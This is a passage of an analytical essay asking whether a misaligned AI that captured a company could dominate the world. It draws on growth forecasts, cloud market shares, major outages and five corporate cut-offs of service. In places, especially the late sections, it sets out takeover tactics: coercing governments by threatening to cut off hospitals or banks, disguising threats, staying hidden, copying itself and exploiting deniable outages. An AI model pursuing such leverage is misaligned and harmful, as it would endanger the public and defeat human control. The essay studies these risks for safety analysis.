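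The change followed an objection in the online discussion of the essay. The objector also pointed out that the first doubling could take longer than a month. If copying became twice as fast every three doublings, a company whose first doubling took about 2.4 months would still reach $400 trillion in time. Davidson replied that the most plausible case might be a lead of about six months, initial capital of about $250 billion, which is close to Amazon's current budget, and doublings that start at about a month and get faster. At a constant month per doubling, $250 billion would become only $16 trillion in six months, so his case depends on the doublings getting faster. Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

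A commenter who had worked on AI 2027 thought he was too cautious. In the commenter's view, a company six months ahead could sell software, drugs and games, spend the income on raw materials and labor, and build a robot economy that eventually no longer needed customers. The commenter gave a chance of between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AI could design and build microscopic machines for this purpose within three months.

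### How fast factories could copy themselves

A different method gives about the same doubling time as Davidson's first estimate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated that all these industries together could reproduce themselves in about a year if robots replaced the workers and all output went into expansion. Robots are not the main constraint, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), Binder finds that the economy would still double in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects.

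These figures describe an economy already arranged for growth, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow that fast. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) models the shift between the two sector by sector, using energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. In this model, energy production could not double within two years of full automation, even with full reinvestment. Binder thinks about four years is more likely, with the next doubling taking roughly half as long.

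A simpler model in part 2 comes closer to the case of one company. Investors divert a fixed share of American output each year to a separate robot economy, which reinvests everything it makes. The robot economy matches the existing one in about five years if they divert 13%, and in about twelve if they divert 0.1%. The far smaller budget therefore adds only about seven years, and the length of the monopoly matters far more. At one doubling per year, a company whose monopoly lasted only nine months would have to start with about $238 trillion to reach $400 trillion.

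Binder assumes that production methods stay as they are, but superhuman AI might improve them greatly. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives about six months as today's best time for building a large plant, citing the 168 days Tesla took in Shanghai, and suggests that robot crews could plausibly cut this to three to six months. But even if a plant took only three months, a company doubling every month would have to grow its total capital eightfold before that plant opened. It would need equipment that can make many times its own value within weeks, which nobody has yet built.

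Chip production may be harder to expand than production of other equipment. In the discussion of part 1, one reader argues that chips could hold back the whole expansion, since chipmaking is very complex and has long lead times, and extra money may not speed it up enough. Binder doubts this because chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, though he says he has not studied the question in detail.

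### How long the monopoly could last

Ajeya Cotra observes that the leading developers are only a few months apart. In June 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the United States to lead in AI by about two months at the start of 2027. If they are right, no American company will lead the rest of the world by much more than that. At one doubling a month, $1 trillion would grow to $4 trillion in two months.

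Such a lead would matter more if AI greatly sped up AI research, as Cotra also argues. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI fully automated AI research. If no other bottleneck appeared, central estimates from past data imply that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months, and a year's progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent such an acceleration. Training runs that last three months or more could also slow it.

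Even a much wider gap in ability would not by itself give the company more time to build factories, because a rival on the same path would still reach each stage two months later. Better AI might speed up construction, but to lengthen its monopoly the company would have to hold its rivals back. It might buy up chips, sabotage rivals, or, as in Kastner's scenario, persuade a government to hand over rivals' computing power. Without such measures, rivals would catch up once progress in software leveled off.

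### Copying and suppliers

Even if the company has no equal rival, other firms might copy its products. Davidson considers copying the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. Japan and China grew quickly by adopting technologies that others had invented, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how to copy it. Davidson expects copying to be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can refuse sales that would help its competitors, while a government has to restrain many firms that would profit from them. A captured company might refuse such sales especially consistently, since sales managers who wanted to make them could not overrule the AI.

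The commenter who worked on AI 2027 thinks copying would come too late to matter, because human engineers take months to understand and reproduce a new machine. If invention were a hundred times faster, the machine would be obsolete before their copy was ready. Davidson replies that the engineers would have capable AI too. He concedes that they might not be able to overcome a six-month lead during a very fast intelligence explosion. Much therefore depends on whether they could buy AI nearly as good as the leader's.

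Even with secrecy, the company would still depend on its suppliers. Most of the world's factories, materials and workers are outside the United States. If foreign firms build the company's robots, they and the governments that tax them may keep part of the gains. ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, could demand a large share of the gains, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Davidson thinks replacing ASML would take months even with superb AI, because the firm built its plants with many years of its suppliers' output. The commenter answers that the AI could buy ASML, bribe its staff or trick its managers. Bribery and trickery depend on the AI's skill at handling people, so this part of the economic argument depends on the same exceptional ability that the scenarios assume.

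### Output and control

Davidson's company has to do all this without government intervention, and he says the government would have very strong reasons to intervene because the company could convert its factories to make weapons. Binder argues that regulation could slow an automated economy but would be unlikely to stop it, since any country that allowed one would soon be much richer than those that refused. Competition between countries also makes it less likely that only one company would be growing. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Four times the production of one competitor may still be less than the production of all competitors combined.

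Producing more than everyone else would also not mean controlling them. A fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which would probably eventually make it possible to remove an opponent's ability to strike back. Until then, nuclear-armed states could still threaten the company.

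### What forecasters expect

In October 2024, 32 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance to *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* The forecast was still 7% in February 2025, fell to 3% by July, when there were 58 forecasters, and was 6% in November. Forecasters that month also gave a 6% chance to *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024). These are guesses by a few dozen people about something without precedent, and they cover companies under human control as well as those captured by a misaligned AI.

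Expectations about growth may help explain the low numbers. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that the first AGI would come from a for-profit corporation. But they expected the world economy to be growing by only about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, which would double it in nearly ten years. Anyone who expects output to double every year, as in Binder's calculation, has reason to give a single company better odds. The forecasters thought a government was much more likely to take over a company. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 23% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029.

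## What market data and outages show about corporate reach

No company runs the machines that everyone else depends on. If one did, its AI would not have to outgrow the rest of the world. Instead, different firms lead in cloud computing, phones, messaging, satellites and payments, and each kind of business gives its owner different powers over customers.

### Cloud computing

Organizations worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon took 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures that Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Together these three had 61%, and Alibaba and Oracle came next with 4% each. For the previous quarter, CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives the top three a combined 67%, but the individual shares it lists (28%, 20% and 15%) add up to 63%.

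Their combined share rose from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but has now fallen back. The three companies' cloud revenue still rose by about half in the past year, from roughly $67 billion a quarter to $102 billion, because the market grew so fast.

A company's share of spending does not show how many customers depend on it, or how badly. SpaceX, the rocket company that now also develops AI, ranks sixth with 3% of the market, or about $5 billion in the quarter. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business news article about SpaceX's stock-market filing. If Synergy counts all of that money, one customer makes up about three-quarters of SpaceX's share. A hospital that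 rents a single server for its patient records barely affects the figures, yet it may have far more trouble replacing its provider than Anthropic would.

### Updates, messages and payments

Apple's iOS and Google's Android run almost all the world's smartphones, and Microsoft's Windows runs most desktop and laptop computers. Apple counted more than 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, and Microsoft counted more than 1.4 billion running Windows in 2025. These devices accept a system update only if it carries a digital signature made with the right secret key. Whoever controls the key and the update servers can change the software on all the devices that accept that key.

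Apple updates iPhones directly. Google can update many Android components itself, but Samsung and other manufacturers adapt Android and release their versions on their own schedules. A captured Google would therefore have less control over Android phones than a captured Apple would have over iPhones.

About 3.5 billion people a day used at least one of Meta's apps in late 2025, chiefly Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's software determines what appears in Facebook and Instagram feeds. Meta can't ordinarily read WhatsApp messages, because the sender's phone encrypts them and only the recipient's phone can decrypt them. But Meta writes the app, so it could release a version that secretly copies messages, though outside researchers who reverse-engineer new versions might notice.

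Visa processed about 258 billion payments in its 2025 financial year. The European Central Bank found that 13 of the 20 countries then using the euro relied entirely on international card schemes, such as Visa and Mastercard. Elsewhere, public bodies and banks have built large alternatives. India's instant payment system, UPI, was handling more than 20 billion payments a month by late 2025, close to Visa's monthly average worldwide. Brazil's central bank runs a similar system called Pix.

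### Governments as customers

Governments also keep sensitive work on these companies' machines. In 2022 the US Defense Department awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and it can move work among the four. Amazon and Microsoft run separate data centers for classified data that have no connection to the public internet, so a command that shut down either company's ordinary cloud would not automatically reach them.

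Separation still leaves the government dependent on the company's staff and software. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain Defense Department systems by passing instructions to "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who often lacked the skill to judge the commands they entered. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for this work. Escorts who can't judge an engineer's instructions would also struggle to judge instructions from a misaligned AI.

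### Who owns the machines that run frontier AI

Some frontier developers own both their models and much of the hardware that runs them, while others mainly rent hardware, often from competitors. The cloud shares in the table come from Haranas.

| Company | Main AI models | Share of cloud spending | Other reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | 26% | Online shopping, home devices |
| Microsoft | MAI; also uses OpenAI's | 19% | Windows, office software, business logins |
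| Google | Gemini | 16% | Android, search, YouTube |
| Alibaba | Qwen | 4% | Online shopping |
| SpaceX | Grok | 3% | Rocket launches, satellite internet, X |
| Anthropic | Claude | 2% | Business software that uses Claude |
| OpenAI | GPT | About 1% | ChatGPT |

Anthropic and OpenAI appear here as sellers of cloud services, but they rent most of their computing power. Anthropic's suppliers include Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and OpenAI's include Microsoft and Oracle. If a misaligned AI captured Anthropic, its suppliers could switch off the machines the AI ran on. Google owns its data centers, so if an AI captured Google, an outsider would need the power to enter those data centers or cut their electricity to stop it.

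A supplier might hesitate to cut off a valuable customer. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year, while SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, according to 虎嗅网. An AI with several suppliers could also move its work if one cut it off, unless the suppliers acted together.

### SpaceX after its merger with xAI

SpaceX combines more of these businesses than most companies. It launches rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink. In February 2026 it merged with xAI, which develops the Grok models and had already taken over X, a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

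SpaceX has launched more than 80% of all the mass sent into orbit each year since 2023, Fortune (2026) reported from the company's May 2026 stock-market filing. At the end of March 2026, its Starlink service had about 9,600 satellites and 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and territories. Starlink had 2.3 million subscribers in 2023, according to Tunguz, an investor who analyzed the filing. Its satellites make up 75% of all active satellites that can maneuver. The nearest rivals were far behind in May. OneWeb had just over 600 satellites, and Amazon had not yet opened its Leo service to the public, according to Outlook Business. Amazon has bought launches from SpaceX to put its satellites in orbit.

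Starlink's ten million subscriptions are few compared with the billions of people who use cables and mobile networks. Starlink is important because some of its customers, such as ships, remote villages and armies in the field, have no good alternative. This gives SpaceX a strong hold on communications in particular places, but not on most of the world's communications.

The company's ownership also affects how an AI might capture it. 虎嗅网 reported that Elon Musk, the chief executive, held 85.1% of the votes before the listing. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If an AI deceived or persuaded him, or if he came to depend on its advice, it would face little opposition from other shareholders, and few people could overrule him. His control would also let him stop the AI quickly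 if he grew suspicious.

SpaceX can't yet pay for its AI ambitions from its own income, so it needs investors and large customers. Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, but the whole company made an operating loss of $2.6 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI business took in $0.8 billion and spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings.

SpaceX plans to put satellites that run AI into orbit from 2028 at the earliest, and it has announced a chip-making project with Tesla and Intel. Police could not enter a data center in orbit, but its operators would still need launch sites and ground stations on some country's territory.

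### Outages as unplanned experiments

On July 19, 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the program that protects its customers' Windows computers. The program tried to read data that was not there, and because it ran deep inside the operating system, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had failed, according to Microsoft.

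A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet airlines, hospitals and banks around the world had to stop or delay work. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. The damage depended more on how important the machines were than on how many crashed. Macs and Linux computers kept working. CrowdStrike lost access to the machines it had broken, but their owners could still recover them, often by sending technicians to each computer to delete a file by hand. About 97% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's program were back online within six days.

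The Amazon failure of October 2025 began in one group of data centers in northern Virginia. Two copies of an automated program tried to update the internet address of a widely used database at nearly the same time and left the address blank. Other Amazon services that depended on the database then failed. Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received more than 17 million user reports about services from over 3,500 companies.

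Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but customers could not reliably start new servers in the region until about 14 hours after the failure began. Servers already running mostly stayed up, so the control plane had failed more completely than the machines it manages. Most of Amazon's data centers elsewhere also stayed up, but some services abroad stopped because they relied on functions in Virginia, often without their users knowing it.

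Microsoft's email service failed on November 12, 2026, because of a July update that had caused no trouble until then. Microsoft had tested the update mainly on servers with fewer processor cores than its newest machines (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). On machines with more cores, parts of a program could block one another under heavy load until the server stopped responding. Extra traffic from the Teams chat service reached the email gateways during the busiest North American hours, while maintenance had reduced their capacity, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). When a server failed, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then failed too. At the lowest point, within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

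During a global Microsoft outage in November 2026, Downdetector received reports from 74 countries and territories within an hour, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage*. Nobody knows how many people lost service, but Microsoft had more than 450 million paid business subscriptions, and the governments of Japan, Singapore and Australia all reported problems. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes by Microsoft's preliminary count, though the email expert Tony Redmond (2026) writes in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that he lost service for just under 18 hours. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing changes could not quickly reverse one made months earlier, and waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they restarted. Ordinary Windows computers did not have the defect, so people could still work on files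 stored on their own machines.

Several other systems failed within days. On November 13 a newly installed router overwhelmed the Federal Aviation Administration's network, and the agency halted takeoffs across the United States. The halt lasted about five hours, according to *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026). Airlines canceled nearly 20,000 flights, according to *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026). Because the failure was in one agency's network, it is better evidence of dependence on computers than of any company's worldwide reach.

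A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments on November 16, and an internal update interrupted Apple's App Store the next day. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified messages. Officials and the affected companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The director of national intelligence traced the NSA outage to urgent fixes for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that websites around the world use. If AI keeps finding serious flaws this quickly, customers will have less time to check updates before installing them, which would also make it easier for a captured company to slip in a change of its own.

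In each corporate outage, engineers were trying to restore service. An AI that wanted the service to stay off could lock them out, so a deliberate shutdown might last longer. But customers waited because they expected the service to return soon. If they had known it would not, many would have started moving to a substitute, and governments could have sent people into the data centers. Recovery from a deliberate shutdown could therefore take more or less time than recovery from these outages.

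None of these companies gained authority over its customers from an outage. A company captured by a misaligned AI could demand something in return for restoring service, but the demand would reveal the danger to everyone at once. Access that doesn't disrupt service would be more useful to an AI that needed to stay hidden.

### The stolen signing key

Hackers gained that kind of access in 2023. When someone logs in to an online service, the identity system issues a token, a small file confirming who they are, and signs it with a secret key. Other services accept the signature without requiring a password again. Anyone with the key can therefore forge tokens that identify them as someone else.

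A group that Microsoft linked to China acquired one of the company's signing keys. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for business and government email too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated, found that the key and the flaw together could have opened essentially any account on Microsoft's business email service worldwide. The hackers used them against 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The intrusion lasted at least six weeks, during which the victims' email kept working normally.

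State Department staff, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. They had paid for detailed activity logs and written a rule that alerted them to unusual access to their mail. But Microsoft supplied those logs. A captured company would already own the key that the thieves had to steal, and it could leave its own activity out of the logs it gives customers.

The stolen key let the hackers read mail but not decide what the State Department did. Private messages can reveal an official's plans or provide material for blackmail. A forged login to an administrator's account could do more, because administrators can change settings, create accounts and delete files. Even so, an official who receives a strange order can phone the apparent sender. The theft is strong evidence that one company's identity system can give access to many governments' systems at once, but much weaker evidence that an intruder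 could run those governments.

### Backups and China's separate systems

Customers can limit a provider's power over them by keeping copies elsewhere. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the cloud systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. The fund had kept duplicates in two of Google's locations, and the deletion removed both. Surviving backups, including some at another provider, helped it recover, and members began to regain access to their accounts after about a week. A backup saves the records, but rebuilding the systems that use them takes time, and staff may not be able to reach the backup if they need the failed provider's identity system to log in. Smaller organizations often have no second provider.

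China is a much larger obstacle to worldwide reach. Synergy Research Group (2017) found that the leading cloud companies ranked in a similar order in every region except China, and Chinese firms still serve most of that market. Besides Alibaba, these firms include Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the country's three big telephone operators, which each have about 1% of the world market, according to Haranas. The Chinese government blocks Facebook, WhatsApp and most of Google's services. People there send messages on WeChat and pay with WeChat, Alipay or UnionPay cards. CrowdStrike's faulty update did little damage in China because few organizations there used its software.

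China's separation from American technology companies is incomplete. Many Chinese offices use Windows, millions of people have iPhones, and most phones run software based on Android, though without Google's services. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services in China, but local companies operate the data centers. A captured American company could use these links to cause damage in China, but it would have far less reach there than in Europe.

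China also has its own frontier developers and nuclear weapons, so a captured American company could not ignore it. A captured Alibaba would have deep reach in China but only 4% of the world's cloud spending. In AI 2027, the two countries' AIs overcome this division by bargaining with each other.

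## Cases in which a company cut off a state, an army or a firm

In a cut-off, unlike an outage, someone decides to stop service. Five cut-offs since 2022 are the closest available evidence on whether a company's reach lets it impose its will on a customer.

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the pattern behind such cases "weaponized interdependence". Worldwide networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are. Whoever controls a hub can watch its traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut somebody out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European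 sanctions and American pressure.

In this theory, governments hold the power because they can legally compel the firm that runs the hub. A company captured by a misaligned AI would not need legal authority, because its own staff and software can cut off service. The cases are therefore relevant here mainly as evidence of who decided to cut off service and what the cutoff achieved.

### Starlink over Kherson

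In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops trying to retake the Kherson region from Russia relied on SpaceX's Starlink service to communicate. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Elon Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage in parts of the region. Staff complied and deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to the Reuters investigation, published in The Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at the town of Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

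Musk's reason is unclear. The three sources believed he feared that Russia would answer Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons, a fear some senior American officials shared. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk had written in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing." Reuters could not establish exactly when he gave the order or how long the outage lasted.

Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could explain little. Ukraine lost some of its trust in Starlink but kept using it because it had no equally good alternative. By April 2025 it had received more than 50,000 terminals.

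Reuters distinguishes this episode from a better-known one near Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that the area had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. If Musk's version is right, he influenced a military operation without withdrawing existing service.

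### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

The Indian refiner Nayara Energy owns about 8% of the country's refining capacity and about 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. On July 18, 2025, the European Union included Nayara, which has Russian owners, in its sanctions against Russia. Days later, the sanctions led Microsoft, an American company, to cut off Nayara's email, Teams chat service and access to its own data.

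Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an injunction, arguing that Microsoft had acted only on its own interpretation of the sanctions. Rediff (2025) reported that Microsoft restored full service on July 30, shortly before the hearing. The court recorded that the immediate complaint was settled and told Nayara it could return if the trouble recurred, but did not rule on whether Microsoft had been entitled to stop service. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced Microsoft's decision to restore it. However, The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that Microsoft was also in talks with the EU, and the company may have changed its reading of the rules.

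Nayara cut production at its refinery. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. Losing email was embarrassing and inconvenient for Nayara, but the refinery could not do without the ships.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

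In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* states that a data center in the Netherlands held up to 8,000 terabytes of the data. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. No government had ordered this. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, "We are a company," and said that companies decide what to offer their customers. Employees had been protesting against the contracts for months.

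Microsoft says it never looked at the recordings. Its investigators used only the company's own business records, and Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. A company captured by a misaligned AI could ignore those commitments.

The data had left the Netherlands soon after the Guardian's story, before Microsoft acted. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* notes that the Israeli ministry apparently planned to move it to a competitor's cloud. According to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, Israeli defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google by May 2026, leaving Microsoft mostly with simple applications such as office software. Both sides still wanted to renew the contract, but for less. The cut-off enforced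 Microsoft's rule on its own machines but probably did not end the surveillance.

The case also exposed divisions inside Microsoft. The head of its Israeli office left after an inquiry into whether local managers had been open about how the ministry used the company's systems. The inquiry examined "conflicting loyalties" among staff in Tel Aviv, some of whom had served in Unit 8200 or were still reservists in it, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. Divided loyalties could also hinder an AI that wanted to cut off an army if it relied on employees who might warn the customer.

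### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, while the court was pursuing a case against Israeli leaders. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk up to 20 years in prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

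Smith denied that Microsoft had ended its services to the court. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court since February and referred to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". This wording confirms that Khan lost access but does not show whether the company or the court disabled his account. In either case, the reason was the American sanctions.

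The International Criminal Court continued its investigations after losing one account, but the fear of losing everything disrupted its work more, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Staff backed up evidence, planned for Microsoft's departure and spent time working out what the sanctions forbade. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. By late September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

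On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. American firms have six months to end their business with it, according to *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026). The Treasury also issued an exemption covering information technology services, according to *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (Xinhua, 2026). The court's president said the court would continue its work.

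The International Criminal Court remained exposed to American pressure after leaving Microsoft. In September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026).

### Visa and Mastercard in Russia

On March 5, 2022, nine days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Visa and Mastercard announced they would suspend operations in Russia. Regulators had already required Mastercard to block several financial institutions, but the company went beyond this requirement by suspending operations in the whole country (Mastercard, 2022). Visa's chief executive said the invasion had compelled the company to act, and President Biden welcomed the decision (The Moscow Times, *Visa, Mastercard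 Suspend Operations in Russia*, 2022).

Cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad, and foreign cards stopped working in Russia. But Russians could still use their Visa and Mastercard cards in Russian shops and cash machines. Russia's central bank runs the system that processes all domestic card payments, and Mastercard said it could not block these payments.

Russia had built this system after an earlier cut-off in 2014, when American sanctions over its annexation of Crimea led Visa and Mastercard to stop serving several Russian banks. Russia set up a national processor that year and later introduced its own card, Mir. Mir could not replace the networks abroad because only a handful of countries, most of them former Soviet states, accepted it, according to PYMNTS's *Russia’s Payments System Gets Around Mastercard, Visa Departure*. The suspension therefore hurt travelers and people who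 bought from foreign shops, but it did not stop the war or everyday trade.

### Whether a company or a government decided

Only two of the five decisions seem to have been the company's alone.

| Cut-off | What governments had done | The company's freedom to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink, Kherson | Gave no known order | Full; one man decided |
| Nayara Energy | The EU sanctioned the refiner | Disputed; Microsoft reversed itself within days |
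| Israeli intelligence unit | Gave no known order | Full, but under pressure from staff and the press |
| ICC prosecutor | The United States sanctioned him | Little; breaking sanctions is a crime |
| Visa and Mastercard | Ordered blocks on some banks | Wide; they chose to leave entirely |

The Kherson case gives the most reason to worry about a captured company, because employees carried out an unexplained order in the middle of a battle, and neither the Ukrainian army nor American officials knew who had given it. An AI that controlled the chief executive's decisions, or the software that manages the terminals, might cut off an army in the same way. Even so, such a cutoff would have changed only one battle, not the course of the war.

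Government backing made a cut-off much harder to escape. The Israeli ministry could move its data to Microsoft's competitors, because nobody had told them not to serve it. Khan could not have switched to another American provider, and even a Dutch one came to fear serving his court. The US government can bar every American supplier from serving a customer, while a captured Microsoft can withdraw only its own products and services. The government can also restrict AI models, as it did when it made Anthropic withdraw two in June 2026.

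### Withdrawal as a threat

None of the companies demanded authority over its target in return for restoring service, so the cases show what happens after a cut-off but give only indirect evidence of what somebody could gain by threatening one.

The value of a threat to cut off a service depends largely on how long the customer would need to replace it. If a country would lose $1 billion a day without the service and needs 30 days to replace it, a cut-off would cost it about $30 billion, so it has reason to refuse any demand that would cost more. If preparation reduces the 30 days to three, the threat is worth a tenth as much. The company could still cut off the service after the country gives in, so the country also has to count the cost of later demands.

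The first cut-off usually does the most harm, because the target can then move to alternatives. Russia used the eight years between the first and second withdrawals of card services to move its domestic payments to a system the card companies could not cut off. The International Criminal Court replaced its office software within a year of announcing the change. Ukraine is the exception, because it still had no alternative as good as Starlink.

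Substitutes worked in these cases partly because few customers were moving at the same time. Amazon and Google could take on some Israeli military units, but they could not take on all of Microsoft's customers in a week. An AI that cut off a whole continent would leave most of its victims waiting for capacity, and would also give them all a common enemy.

A threat to cut off service can harm the company that makes it, even if the company never carries it out. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He later retracted the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already begun to examine whether it amounted to notice that SpaceX was ending the contract. A former deputy head of NASA called for contracts to include assurances against a cut-off. Trump could also threaten SpaceX, which has about $22 billion in US government contracts.

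Microsoft has a similar reason for restraint. In *Oral evidence* (2026) to the UK House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward said that a company that willingly cut off its customers "would not have a business for very long". The risk of losing customers would also restrain a misaligned AI that needed their money to pay for chips and electricity, but not one that had its own factories and no further use for customers.

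### Switching off a country's hospitals or banks

Suppose a misaligned AI controls the cloud provider that a country's hospitals use, and it threatens to cut them off unless the government drops an investigation. Doctors could work from paper for a while, but they would be slower and lack patients' records, and some patients would die. If the AI cut off the banks instead, shops could take cash for a few days, but wages and payments to suppliers would stop. To avoid such harm, ministers might well agree to delay the investigation. Even a week's delay could give the AI enough time to copy itself to other machines.

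The AI would find it much harder to gain a lasting hold on the country. Officials who gave in would know that it could repeat the threat, and they could use the time gained to copy records, hire other providers and ask allies for help. The larger the demand, the more reason they would have to accept the damage instead, and no plausible number of days without banking would justify handing over the army.

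Attaching a demand to a cut-off also shows that it was deliberate. When the terminals failed near Kherson, soldiers could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or something else. An AI could keep that ambiguity only by making no demand, and it would then win no concession. If it made a threat, it would expose the company to action by police and soldiers.

The AI could try to disguise the threat. An executive might warn the government that sanctions, unpaid bills or the terms of service could force the company to suspend service, perhaps without knowing that the warning came from the AI rather than the legal department. This would be believable if the AI wanted a higher price or weaker regulation, since companies often ask for these. Asking the government to stop investigating the AI would draw officials' attention to it. A company that gives a legal reason also invites a lawsuit,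 as Microsoft did with Nayara.

If the AI carried out the threat to cut off a customer, it would also lose a source of information. A company that runs a ministry's email may be able to read it, but it stops receiving new messages as soon as it shuts the ministry out. If customers leave for good, the company loses their future data too. Using the chokepoint effect therefore weakens the panopticon effect, which gives an AI that is still gathering strength another reason to leave service running and watch.

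Deniable failures would be most useful to an AI at the moment it took power by other means, since they could assist a takeover but not complete one. An AI about to seize weapons or computing power could disrupt an opponent's communications for a few hours, and by the time the opponent found a substitute, it would no longer matter. The Kherson blackout had this kind of effect on the attempt to surround Beryslav.

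### How governments have tried to depend less on American providers

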